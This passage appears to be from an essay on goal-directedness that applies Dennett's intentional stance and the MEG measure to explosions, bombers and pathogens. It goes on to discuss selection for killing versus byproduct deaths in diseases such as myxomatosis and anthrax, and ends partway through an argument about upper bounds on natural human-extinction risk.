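For Dennett, anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires. To avoid attributing them to everything, he excludes cases where the stance adds no predictive power. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but he points out that we already knew it wouldn't move and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Lightning is a less clear case. An electrician once told Dennett that it "wants" to find the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking another, and the advice helped to protect his water pump.

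If we treat a gas explosion as wanting to kill, we will wrongly predict that the blast would follow the residents to the car park. Treating it as wanting to burn gas gives good predictions, but only because we already know how methane burns. If we know the bomber's aim, we can predict that he will try the back door if the front is locked, even if we know nothing about his brain.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how well we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it is pursuing a particular goal. The calculation has four steps:

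1. Choose a decision to study, list the options, and specify a utility function, which gives each outcome a value according to the supposed goal.
2. For each average utility that is achievable, find the most random policy that achieves it. A policy gives the probability of each option in each situation. Taking the most random one avoids assuming anything beyond the level of success.
3. Out of all these policies, take the one that best predicts the system's actual choices.
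4. Subtract the accuracy of a blind guess that gives every option the same probability.

For a single decision with n options, the score in bits is:

MEG = max over q of E[log₂ q(D | S) − log₂(1/n)]

Here D is the option chosen, S is the situation the chooser observes, and q ranges over the policies from step 2. E is the average over what the system actually does.

Suppose a bomber has to choose between two buildings. A coin toss has decided which one is occupied, and he can see the lights. The supposed goal is to kill people, so the harmful option is the occupied building. Each policy from step 2 chooses that building with some fixed probability, and the best predictor is the one whose probability matches the bomber's own. If he chooses the occupied building with probability p, the formula becomes:

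MEG = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A term with a probability of zero counts as zero. The last column of the table gives a signed version of the score.

| Chance of choosing the occupied building | Score in bits | Signed score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| 0% | 1 | −1 |

Someone who always avoids the occupied building therefore gets the same unsigned score as someone who always attacks it. MacDermott and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to measure how unlikely it is that a result on some goal is an accident, and reliable avoidance is no accident either. They point out that we could make the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random choice. We need that change to identify threats with the score, because without it a demolition worker who checks that every building is empty could score the same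 as a murderer.

The score also depends on how closely a bomber's choices match where people are. A bomber who always bombs the left-hand building, whether or not anyone is inside, kills people half the time and scores zero for killing. If the left-hand building were occupied every night, the same behaviour would score a full bit, because aiming for the left and aiming for people would always lead to the same choice. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a score applies only to the range of situations used to calculate it.

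In the town with 1,024 sites, a bomber who always finds the deadliest one scores 10 bits. If we treat a leak's location as if it were a decision, and every site is equally likely, the leak scores zero. This measure improves on Yudkowsky's, which gave 10 bits to a single accident at the deadliest site.

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid to a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind pushed it off course. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they extended the goal from one square to as many as four. More policies achieve an easier goal, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it.

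The measure doesn't separate ends from means. Suppose a contract killer cares only about money, and the client pays only if the victim dies. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier outcome must be at least as high as its score for the later one. The killer is therefore at least as goal-directed towards the victim's fate as towards the fee. The theorem doesn't apply in this way to the factory, because its profit comes from the goods it sells, not from the illness its fumes cause.

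### When there is no decision to make

Burning gas makes no decisions. If burning is the only option, n is 1, so no policy can predict better than a blind guess and the score is zero for every possible goal. But the mathematics doesn't prevent us from labelling a variable as a decision when nothing is really choosing.

Suppose we describe ignited gas as choosing each night whether to burn, and it always burns. The residents are at home on half of the nights. If its goal were to kill people, we would confidently predict burning on those nights, but we could only guess on the others, because neither option would kill anyone. Our predictions would beat random guessing by an average of half a bit of information per night, so the explosion scores 0.5 for killing. If its goal were to burn gas, we would predict correctly every night, and it would score 1.

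We would expect burning gas to score higher, but neither number means much, because both compare what happened with an alternative that was never possible for ignited gas. MacDermott and colleagues also require that we can run different policies in the same environment, which we can't do with ignited methane. For a process that makes no decisions, it is better to report that the measure doesn't apply than to quote a score.

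### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen, not a property of the system itself. They illustrate this with MacDermott and colleagues' example of a mouse looking for cheese.

If we replace the cheese with a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, we can't tell whether the mouse is pursuing the black hole or wandering at random. They say that whether we call the mouse goal-directed therefore depends on how we set up the problem. This is not much of an objection to MEG, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, and a zero means there is no evidence of a goal. The result would be the same with an asteroid large enough to kill everyone on Earth, since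 where people went would make no difference.

Their point about detail is more serious. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. All three goals predict the same behaviour until someone offers the mouse a different food, and however many goals we rule out, we can always describe more precise ones. They also argue that the calculation becomes impractical when agents respond to one another. If two mice compete, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially.

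In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about agency, the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. To decide whether something has agency, we must choose where its boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal. They argue this philosophically and leave a formal proof for later work.

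Whether a system seems to have a goal can depend on where we draw its boundary. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) uses the example of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules through in one direction only. The gas ends up in one chamber wherever the molecules started. If we leave the demon out of the system, the gas seems to have the goal of shrinking. If we include the demon and its memory, no information about where the molecules started has been lost, because the memory records it. *Agency in Physics* (2020) similarly notes that either a person pushing a piston or the wind can compress a gas. We call the person an agent when we leave out the physical causes of what the person does.

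If these arguments are right, there is no fact about whether an explosion optimises for deaths until someone chooses a description. A person who insisted that it was aimed at its victims would be using an unhelpful description but wouldn't be mistaken. We then couldn't rely on the word "optimised" alone to decide who is to blame or what precautions to take. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would become a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. That may be unwelcome, but it isn't evidence that the arguments are wrong.

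Dennett gives the best reply. Xu and Rivera take his intentional stance to mean that there is no observer-independent truth about which systems are goal-directed agents, but he explicitly rejects this reading. He says we can adopt the stance towards anything, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. They would still miss a real pattern if they didn't see that a stockbroker can place the same order through countless different movements, with the same effect on the market.

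An observer who describes a gas leak as seeking deaths will therefore wrongly predict that the danger will follow the residents when they move, while the same prediction about the bomber will be right. Observers can choose how to describe each case, but their choice doesn't change what happens. Samengo's example supports the same conclusion. If the demon takes weekends off, anyone who believes that the gas wants to shrink will wrongly expect it to shrink on those days.

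This reply still leaves some dependence on the observer. We have to decide which outcomes to ask about and which changes in circumstances to consider, and the evidence may never settle whether the bomber wanted to kill those 40 people or any 40 people. Dennett accepts that two interpretations can sometimes be equally good. But to distinguish the bomber from the leak, we only need to know whether the location of the blast depends on where people are. That has a definite answer once we have specified the circumstances.

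The table below applies the four definitions to deaths. It includes a pathogen lineage (disease-causing microbes and their descendants) in which selection may or may not favour killing the host.

| Definition | Explosion | Pathogen lineage | Bomber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable result | High score if deaths are rare under the baseline | High score if deaths are rare under the baseline | High score if deaths are rare under the baseline |
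| Return to the target after a disturbance | No for deaths, though perhaps yes for burnt gas | Only if selection restores killing after a disturbance | Yes, until the bomb goes off |
| Internal search with a represented objective | No | No on a strict reading | Yes |
| Prediction from a goal | Not applicable without a real choice | Useful for deaths only if selection favours killing | Yes |

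## When disease is selected to kill and when killing is a byproduct

A strain of bacteria, unlike a gas leak, has traits that depend on which earlier bacteria left descendants. If one of those traits kills people, the killing may have helped those bacteria multiply, or it may be a byproduct of something else that did. Natural selection might not count as a search in the strict sense, but biologists and philosophers have ways to distinguish what it favours from the byproducts.

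### Why hearts pump and why they make a noise

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but we would normally say that a heart is for pumping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), most scholars think modern biology, including medicine, can't do without the notions of function and purpose because these notions explain so much.

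In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a general account of function. On his account, the function of a thing is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z results from the thing being there. *Function and Teleology* gives the example of a windscreen wiper, which the manufacturer put on the car because it clears water. Similarly, animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because hearts make a noise.

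Wright's definition of function is too broad. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a hose that carries poisonous gas and springs a leak. The gas knocks out the scientist who was about to mend the hose. The leak remains because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because of the leak, so releasing gas counts as the leak's function under Wright's account.

Karen Neander's account avoids this result by requiring a history of natural selection. For her, the function of a trait is the effect for which selection favoured it in earlier generations, which philosophers call a selected effect. A leak has no earlier generations, so it has no function.

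The main rival is the causal role account. *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes it as counting any causal role a part plays in a complex system as a function, whatever the part's history. This suits a surgeon who wants to know how a body works, but it helps less with fatal diseases, because the toxin that kills a patient plays a causal role whether or not selection ever favoured killing.

### Selection of and selection for

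In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober used his son's toy to explain the difference between a selected effect and a byproduct. The blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) reproduces his description. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls of different sizes and a stack of discs, each with smaller holes than the one above. When the child shakes the cylinder, each ball falls until it reaches a disc whose holes are too small for it, so the smallest balls collect at the bottom.

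In Sober's example, the smallest balls are all green, and they reach the bottom because of their size. There is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small size. Repainting the balls wouldn't change which ones fall through.

The same distinction applies to a virus whose fastest-multiplying strains spread best and also kill the most patients. Lethal strains will become more common, so there is selection of lethal strains. But if they spread because they multiply fast, there is no selection for killing, and the deaths are a byproduct even though the virus becomes deadlier over time. Such cases are common because, as *From Toys to Games* points out, a single gene can affect several traits, which then evolve together even though only one helps the organism survive and reproduce.

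Jerry Fodor thought that this exposed a serious flaw in the idea of selection for a trait. If two traits always occur together, the same organisms survive whichever trait we name. A breeder can intend to select one trait and not the other, but natural selection has no intentions, and Fodor doubted that any general laws could distinguish between the traits instead. If he was right, selected-effect accounts fail, because there is no fact about whether selection favoured hearts for pumping or for thumping, or a virus for multiplying or for killing.

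Fodor discussed a version of the toy in which round red marbles pass through round holes, while square marbles of other colours don't. Sober quotes him as recognising that our intuition depends on what would have happened to a round green marble, which would have gone through.

Sober replies that "selection for" describes causes, and two properties can have different effects even if they always occur together. A square marble is stopped because its corners catch on the edge of the hole, and its colour has no effect on the filter. We can learn this by examining the filter, without a general law about marbles. I think we can do the same in biology, since an animal would live if its heart pumped silently but die if its heart thumped without pumping. Sometimes we won't be able to tell which trait made the difference, but our ignorance wouldn't prove that there was no answer.

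In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin gave a related warning that biologists often wrongly assumed every feature of an organism exists for the use it now has. They used the example of St Mark's in Venice, where pictures fill the spandrels, the tapering spaces between the rounded arches and the dome above them. The spandrels were necessary to support the dome, and the artists made use of them. But the pictures fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spandrels to hold them.

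Bialek (2026), in *Optimization principles, revisited*, treats Gould and Lewontin's argument as a caution about optimisation claims, not an objection to them. He says that anyone who claims a living system maximises something should define that quantity exactly, measure it, and show that it is close to the most the system could achieve. He adds that the spandrels may be an excellent solution to the hard problem of holding up a dome. They are optimised for that, and the space for pictures is a byproduct.

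We can compare a deadly microbe with an imagined mutant that differs only in leaving its host alive. If the mutant would spread less well, selection favours killing. If it would spread equally well, selection neither favours nor opposes killing. If it would spread better, killing is a disadvantage that comes with something else that benefits the microbe's lineage.

### Killing by coincidence

The bacterium that causes tetanus lives in soil and in the guts of animals. When its spores get into a deep wound, where there is little oxygen, they grow and produce a toxin. The toxin reaches the spinal cord and blocks the signals that let muscles relax, and the resulting spasms can stop the patient breathing.

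Patients don't infect anyone else, so there is no chain of human cases through which selection could make the bacterium more or less deadly to people. A mutant that spared its human victims would do about as well as the ordinary strain. *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* lists this kind of accident, where a pathogen ends up in an environment where it doesn't normally live, as one of the standard explanations of virulence (the harm an infection does to its host).

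The lack of transmission is good evidence that selection didn't favour killing people, but it doesn't explain why the bacterium makes the tetanus toxin. The toxin takes energy to make, so it would be surprising if it had never benefited the bacterium. One speculative explanation is that it kills other animals, whose carcasses give the bacterium food and protection from oxygen. If this is right, the toxin evolved partly to kill, but human deaths contributed almost nothing to its evolution.

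### Selection inside one patient

Poliovirus multiplies mainly in the gut and spreads through faeces. It causes permanent paralysis in roughly one infection in 200 by destroying nerve cells that control muscles. Virus particles in the spinal cord have no route to another person. Similarly, about one person in ten carries meningococcal bacteria in the nose and throat, usually without illness. The bacteria spread from there, but those that get into the fluid around the brain and cause meningitis can't spread to another person.

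In 1994 the biologists Bruce Levin and James Bull suggested that such diseases result from short-sighted evolution. Microbes multiply and mutate inside a patient, so selection can act there before they infect anyone else. If a variant of poliovirus multiplies ten times as fast in the spinal cord as the ordinary virus, it will soon outnumber the ordinary virus there. But the virus spreads to other people from the gut, so the variant's success in the spinal cord ends with the patient's infection.

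Selection favours the variant because it grows in nerve cells. The variant would gain just as much if the patient could somehow keep moving, so selection doesn't favour paralysis or death even within the patient.

Biologists dispute how often the microbes evolve inside the patient. The live polio vaccine contains weakened strains, and some of the mutations that weaken them can reverse within days in a vaccinated child's gut. The virus spreads from the gut, so a change that helps it grow there may both help it reach other people and make it more dangerous to nerves. Paralysis would then be a side effect of a trait that helps the virus spread.

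In a 2017 study, John Lees and colleagues compared bacteria from the blood and brain fluid of hundreds of meningitis patients and found no sign of genetic adaptation between the two. The bacteria may have adapted earlier, on their way from the throat to the blood. If they didn't, meningitis is closer to an accident, like tetanus. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same disease, since a microbe may reach a tissue by accident and then evolve there.

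### Killing as a cost of transmission

A host's death is a problem for a microbe that spreads between living hosts. *Reconciling Pasteur and Darwin to control infectious diseases* credits the pathologist Theobald Smith with one of the first theories about this, that highly virulent strains should lose out because they kill the hosts they depend on. This became the avirulence hypothesis, which holds that every parasite eventually becomes harmless. *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* notes that researchers could not confirm any such universal trend.

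In the 1980s, Roy Anderson and Robert May, and separately Paul Ewald, argued that harm to the host could come with an advantage for the microbe. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* explains the usual mechanism. Microbes that replicate faster reach larger numbers inside the host, which makes the host more infectious each day. But they also do more damage, so the host may die sooner and have fewer days to infect others.

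We can put this trade-off into a formula:

R₀ = β/(μ + α + γ)

- R₀ is the average number of new infections that one infected host causes when all the other hosts are susceptible.
- β is the transmission rate, the number of hosts that one infected host infects per day in those conditions.
- μ is the daily death rate from other causes.
- α is virulence, the extra daily death rate that the infection causes.
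- γ is the daily rate of recovery.

The sum μ + α + γ is the total rate at which infections end, so dividing 1 by it gives the average length of an infection in days. R₀ is therefore the number of new infections per day multiplied by that length.

If β didn't depend on α, R₀ would be highest with no virulence at all, as the avirulence hypothesis predicts. But suppose that transmission rises with virulence, with diminishing returns. *Virulence and Pathogen Multiplication* describes this as an assumption that Anderson, May and Ewald shared. A simple version is β = b√α, where b is a constant. Making the infection four times as virulent then makes it only twice as transmissible. If μ + γ is 0.1 per day, an infection that never killed would last ten days on average, and the formula becomes:

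R₀ = b√α/(0.1 + α)

| Virulence α, per day | Transmission rate β | Average length of infection | Share of infected hosts killed | R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.16b | 8 days | 20% | 1.26b |
| 0.1 | 0.32b | 5 days | 50% | 1.58b |
| 0.4 | 0.63b | 2 days | 80% | 1.26b |

R₀ peaks where α equals μ + γ, which here is 0.1. In simple models where infection with one strain protects against the others and the disease has settled at a steady level, the strain with the highest R₀ displaces the rest. Deadlier mutants take over if virulence starts at 0.025, and milder ones do if it starts at 0.4. Selection therefore moves virulence to the same level from either side, much as an optimising system in Flint's sense returns to its target.

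Yet selection does not favour death itself. A mutant with the same transmission rate as the strain at the peak, 0.32b, that never killed its host would cause infections lasting ten days instead of five. Its R₀ would be 3.16b, twice as high. Killing persists only because lower virulence always means lower transmission in the model, so no such mutant can arise.

The model also shows how a test based on tracking can mislead. Suppose that hosts start to recover faster, so that μ + γ rises to 0.2. At first the infection kills only a third of its hosts. Selection then raises α to 0.2, and the infection kills half of them again. Selection is increasing R₀, and the share of deaths returns to half because of the square root in the formula. An observer who recorded only deaths might conclude instead that selection favoured killing half the hosts. To distinguish these explanations, we have to ask what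 would happen if transmission and death were no longer linked.

A peak at moderate virulence depends on transmission rising more slowly as virulence increases. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* points out that if transmission instead rises faster and faster, the parasite does best at maximum virulence. With β = bα², for example, R₀ rises from 0.05b at α = 0.1 to 0.32b at α = 0.4, and keeps rising. Few researchers have tested which shape applies in real diseases.

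Assessments of the evidence for the trade-off hypothesis differ. *Virulence and Pathogen Multiplication* says that the predicted outcome, low but not zero virulence, matches most observations. *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* says that data support the hypothesis poorly, although it has received more attention than any other explanation. Both assessments can be right, because many theories could predict that diseases cause some harm but less than the maximum. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015) reviewed the predictions and tests in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*. They found some notable successes but concluded that theory and experiment in the field often fail to connect.

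### Myxoma virus in Australian rabbits

The most detailed record of virulence changing in the wild comes from a virus that people released to kill rabbits. Myxoma virus causes only a harmless skin tumour in its natural host, the tapeti, a South American forest rabbit. In European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, which is usually fatal. Kerr, Liu and colleagues (*Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, 2015) think the proteins responsible probably evolved to hold back the tapeti's immune response at the tumour, but in European rabbits they suppress the whole immune system. So the virus's lethality to European rabbits began as a coincidence.

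In 1950, researchers in south-eastern Australia infected wild European rabbits, a major pest there, with myxoma virus at several trial sites. The virus seemed to die out, then reappeared in December and spread across much of the region, carried by mosquitoes that had bred in floodwater. By a rough estimate from the time, it killed tens of millions of rabbits. The original strain killed about 99.8% of the rabbits it infected.

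Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected virus from the field over the following decades and tested each sample on a few laboratory rabbits. The laboratory rabbits had not evolved alongside the virus, so they provided a fixed standard. Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022), in *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, give the grades that the researchers used:

| Virulence grade | Average survival | Rabbits killed |
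|---|---|---|
| I | 13 days or less | about 100% |
| II | 14–16 days | 95–99% |
| IIIA | 17–22 days | 90–95% |
| IIIB | 23–28 days | 70–90% |
| IV | 29–50 days | 50–70% |
| V | not applicable | under 50% |

People released myxoma virus to kill rabbits, but selection favoured less lethal strains. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that within two years, strains that killed 90–99% of rabbits had come to dominate, even though people were still releasing the more lethal original strain. Grade III then remained the most common grade for about 30 years.

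Experiments with mosquitoes suggested why. A mosquito picks up the virus on its mouthparts when it bites infected skin, so transmission depends on how long the skin contains a lot of virus. Grade I strains reached high levels quickly but soon killed the rabbit, while the rabbit's immune system controlled the grade V strain. Grade IV strains kept virus levels high the longest, and mosquitoes transmitted them best.

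If so, grade IV should have taken over, but it didn't, probably because the rabbits were evolving too. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers caught young rabbits that had never had the disease and infected them with the same grade III strain each time. Over seven yearly epidemics, the share that died fell from 90% to 26%. A strain that counts as grade III in laboratory rabbits behaves like a milder one in resistant wild rabbits, so it may take a deadlier strain to keep virus levels high in their skin.

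In an experiment with fleas, which also carry the virus, the rabbits that infected the most fleas were those that stayed ill for several weeks and then died. Rabbits that survived the same strains were poor sources of infection. An immune response that clears the virus both saves the rabbit and stops it infecting others, so death and a long infectious period occur together when the rabbit fails to clear the virus. Nothing suggests that dying made the rabbits more infectious, so the result doesn't support selection for death. The virus would spread even more from a rabbit that stayed infectious for weeks and never died.

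Milder viruses and resistant rabbits also emerged in Europe, though more slowly, after a French landowner released a different strain in 1952. In Britain, grade II strains remained common and made up nearly 36% of samples in 1981. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* says that resistance in rabbits probably selected for greater virulence in turn.

Viruses collected in Australia in the 1990s caused a different disease in laboratory rabbits. They often produced few of the usual swellings, but the rabbits' immune systems collapsed, and some of the viruses killed faster than the 1950 strain. Kerr and colleagues later tested viruses from 2012 to 2015 and found the same kind of sudden death, with bacteria spreading unchecked through the organs. In one trial of five viruses, three were grade I and killed every rabbit within 13 days. A much milder one left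 five of its six rabbits alive on day 19.

Kerr and colleagues propose that selection favoured viruses that prevent inflammation in the skin, because these can multiply there for longer and spread to more insects. In some strains the same suppression of the immune system leaves rabbits open to overwhelming bacterial infection. The return to grade I would then be a byproduct of selection for spread, rather than the result of selection to restore a death rate that resistance had reduced. In an earlier experiment that fits this explanation, antibiotics raised the average survival of rabbits infected with a strain from 1993 from 11.7 to 16.1 days. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and Kerr and colleagues warn against comparing the modern grades directly with the old ones because the disease has changed so much.

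### When a carcass spreads the disease

Anthrax is different because the host's death seems to be part of how it spreads. Grazing animals take in spores from soil or grass. The bacteria multiply to huge numbers in the blood and produce toxins, and the animal may die within days. It passes on few bacteria while alive. After it dies, blood leaks from the body or scavengers tear it open, and bacteria exposed to air turn into spores, which can survive in the ground for years until another animal eats them.

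An anthrax mutant that grew just as well as the ordinary strain but left its host alive would mostly stay inside the animal until the immune system destroyed it. It would spread less than the ordinary strain, the opposite of what we found for the virus in the model. Biologists call a parasite that can spread only by killing its host an obligate killer, and anthrax comes close to being one.

We can adapt the earlier formula to show the difference. Suppose that infection spreads only from animals it has killed, and that each carcass infects s others on average. The chance that an infection ends in death from the disease is α/(μ + α + γ), so:

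R₀ = sα/(μ + α + γ)

With μ + γ still at 0.1 per day, R₀ is zero if the infection never kills, 0.5s if α is 0.1, and 0.8s if α is 0.4. Raising α always raises R₀ as long as s stays the same. In practice s probably depends on when the host dies, because an animal that dies very early contains fewer bacteria to turn into spores. Selection may therefore favour killing the host, but not as fast as possible.

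Field evidence supports the role of carcasses in spreading anthrax. In *Fatal attraction* (2014), Wendy Turner and colleagues reported that grass in Namibia's Etosha National Park grew better where zebras had died of the disease. Grazing animals avoided these places at first but later preferred them, which brought new hosts to the spores.

This shows that death helps anthrax spread today, but not that selection favoured killing for that reason. Researchers watched myxoma strains of different virulence compete over decades, but there is no similar record for anthrax. Selection may have favoured dense growth in the blood, or toxins that disable the immune system, with death following from either. I still think anthrax is the disease in this group for which killing is most plausibly a selected effect, because even dense growth would produce few spores outside a host that survived.

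That conclusion applies to grazing animals. People usually catch anthrax from infected animals, meat or hides, and hardly ever pass it on. Their bodies seldom lie on pasture where other animals graze. So even if selection favoured killing zebras and cattle, a human death from anthrax is a byproduct of that selection, much like a death from tetanus.

### Selection against human defences

Microbes also evolve in response to medicine. Suppose an infection contains a million bacteria, one of which has a mutation that lets it survive an antibiotic. A course of the drug kills 99.9% of the others, leaving about 1,000 and the one resistant cell. The resistant share has risen from one in a million to about one in 1,000. If the survivors all multiply at the same rate and the patient takes the drug again, about half of the bacteria left after the second course will be resistant.

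Resistance is a selected effect in Neander's sense. A gene for an enzyme that destroys penicillin becomes common because the enzyme destroys penicillin. Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, identify overuse of antimicrobial drugs in medicine and farming as a cause of growing resistance.

Resistance in bacteria directly caused an estimated 1.14 million deaths in 2021, and an estimated 4.71 million people died with a resistant infection that contributed to their deaths. The lower figure counts the deaths that would have been avoided if drugs could have treated every resistant infection, and the higher figure counts those that would have been avoided if the resistant infections hadn't happened at all.

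Deaths from antimicrobial resistance fell by more than half among children under five between 1990 and 2021, but rose by over 80% among people aged 70 and older. Resistance is forecast to directly cause 1.91 million deaths in 2050. The University of Oxford (2024), a partner in the research, estimates a total of more than 39 million deaths between now and 2050 without further action.

The World Health Organization was still using that projection in November 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Antibiotiques* (2026). Its latest surveillance report, from October 2025, found that one in six bacterial infections recorded in 2023 no longer responded to the usual treatment. Resistance had also risen in more than 40% of the combinations of bacterium and drug it had monitored since 2018.

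In October 2026, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a new estimate of 50,800 US deaths a year, as ABC News' *Drug-resistant germs are 'growing threat' to US* (2026) reported. Discover's *New CDC Report Puts Drug-Resistant Infections at 9.7 Million* explains that the total includes 11,339 deaths from *C. difficile*, a gut infection that usually isn't resistant. The agency counts it because antibiotic use helps cause it. The agency warns against comparing the total with those in its earlier reports.

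Deaths from antibiotic resistance need not result from selection for killing. *Staphylococcus aureus*, for example, lives harmlessly in the noses of many healthy people. When one of them takes an antibiotic for another illness, the drug can favour resistant strains in the nose. If such a strain later gets into the blood, doctors have fewer drugs that work. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that meticillin resistance in *S. aureus* directly caused 130,000 deaths in 2021, up from 57,200 in 1990. These deaths are byproducts, but the bacteria are still an adaptive threat, meaning one that changes in response to the defences against it.

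## Natural threats to the species: risk, drift or pressure

Unlike the deaths considered so far, human extinction would leave no one alive. Most of its likely natural causes, such as asteroids and very large volcanic eruptions, don't reproduce or evolve. Yet more than 99% of the species that have ever existed are now extinct, which raises the question of whether some common pressure drives species to extinction. To answer that, it helps to know first how large the natural risk to humans can be.

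### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have already survived to set a limit on the rate. We can't measure the rate directly because humans have never gone extinct. The survival record covers every natural cause at once, including any that nobody has thought of, which adding up the known dangers would miss.

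Suppose the chance of extinction is the same every year, and call it μ. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − μ, so the chance of surviving T years in a row is:

(1 − μ)^T ≈ e^(−μT)

Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so 200,000 years is a cautious estimate of how long humans have survived. If the natural extinction risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about 0.6 in a million. If the risk were 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000.

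Starting the record earlier gives tighter limits:

| Start of the record | Years survived | Annual risk that gives the record a 1 in 10 chance | Annual risk that gives it a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
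| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These figures are the chances of seeing this record if the risk were at a given level. How likely each level of risk is, given the record, also depends on how likely it seemed beforehand. Someone who initially thought a risk of 1 in 14,000 was a million times more likely than a negligible one would now consider the two equally likely, but few people have any reason to start with that belief.

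Other evidence is consistent with these limits. The highest estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which gives each species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit Earth about once every 6 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

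Of the natural threats, volcanoes come closest to the 1 in 14,000 limit. By one estimate, eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen about once every 17,000 years. But few such eruptions, if any, would cause human extinction. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves. The largest eruption of the past two million years took place about 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

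### What the bound leaves out

The calculation covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history. It places no limit on the risk from nuclear war, engineered diseases or human-made climate change, which our ancestors didn't face. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, his lower estimate would imply a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction for that year, more than four times the cautious limit on natural risk.

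Some dangers are partly natural. An infection that once would have killed only the people of one valley can now spread by plane, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The bound still helps show how much modern conditions must have increased the danger for a given estimate to be true. For natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, it must be at least 14 times as dangerous as it used to be.

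A low rate also does not show that human intelligence protected us. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that 300,000 years is too short a record to support confident claims about the survival value of general intelligence, and *Homo erectus* lasted far longer than we have.

The bound also applies whatever the cause of extinction would be. In the simplest version of the model, humanity faces the same small chance of disaster every year, whatever people do to protect themselves, which is a fair description of the risk from an asteroid. But the bound applies equally to a natural process that steers towards our extinction. If such a process has existed throughout human history, our survival so far means it has been weak or very slow.

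### Could survivors have seen anything else?

A worry about this reasoning is that people who study their past will always find that their ancestors survived, because nobody can look back on the extinction of their own lineage.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the rate of catastrophes that destroy observers, because nobody could be left to observe some histories. Those histories are the "shadow". In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had already applied the same reasoning to the whole planet. They suggested that if intelligent life needs at least 4.6 billion years to appear, we would see no sterilisation in Earth's past even if a typical region of space were sterilised every 1,000 years.

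Histories that produce observers can include catastrophes. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) considers the impact that helped to end the age of the dinosaurs about 65 million years ago. Only an impact within a narrow range of sizes would have caused the kind of mass extinction that led to humans today.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much difference this could make. They added a second event to their model, the point when a species becomes able to date fossils and study its own past. They tried four assumptions about when this happens: at random at a constant rate, at random at a rising rate, after several random steps, or after a fixed time.

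With a constant rate, the effect is small. Suppose that a species like ours would typically need a million years to develop science, but that extinction usually comes within 1,000. The few species that succeed must be unusually quick, and on average they do it in about 1,000 years. Their scientists would look back on a short past, not one of 200,000 years. Even if science develops as slowly as we like, the corrected formula only approaches:

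(1 + μT)e^(−μT)

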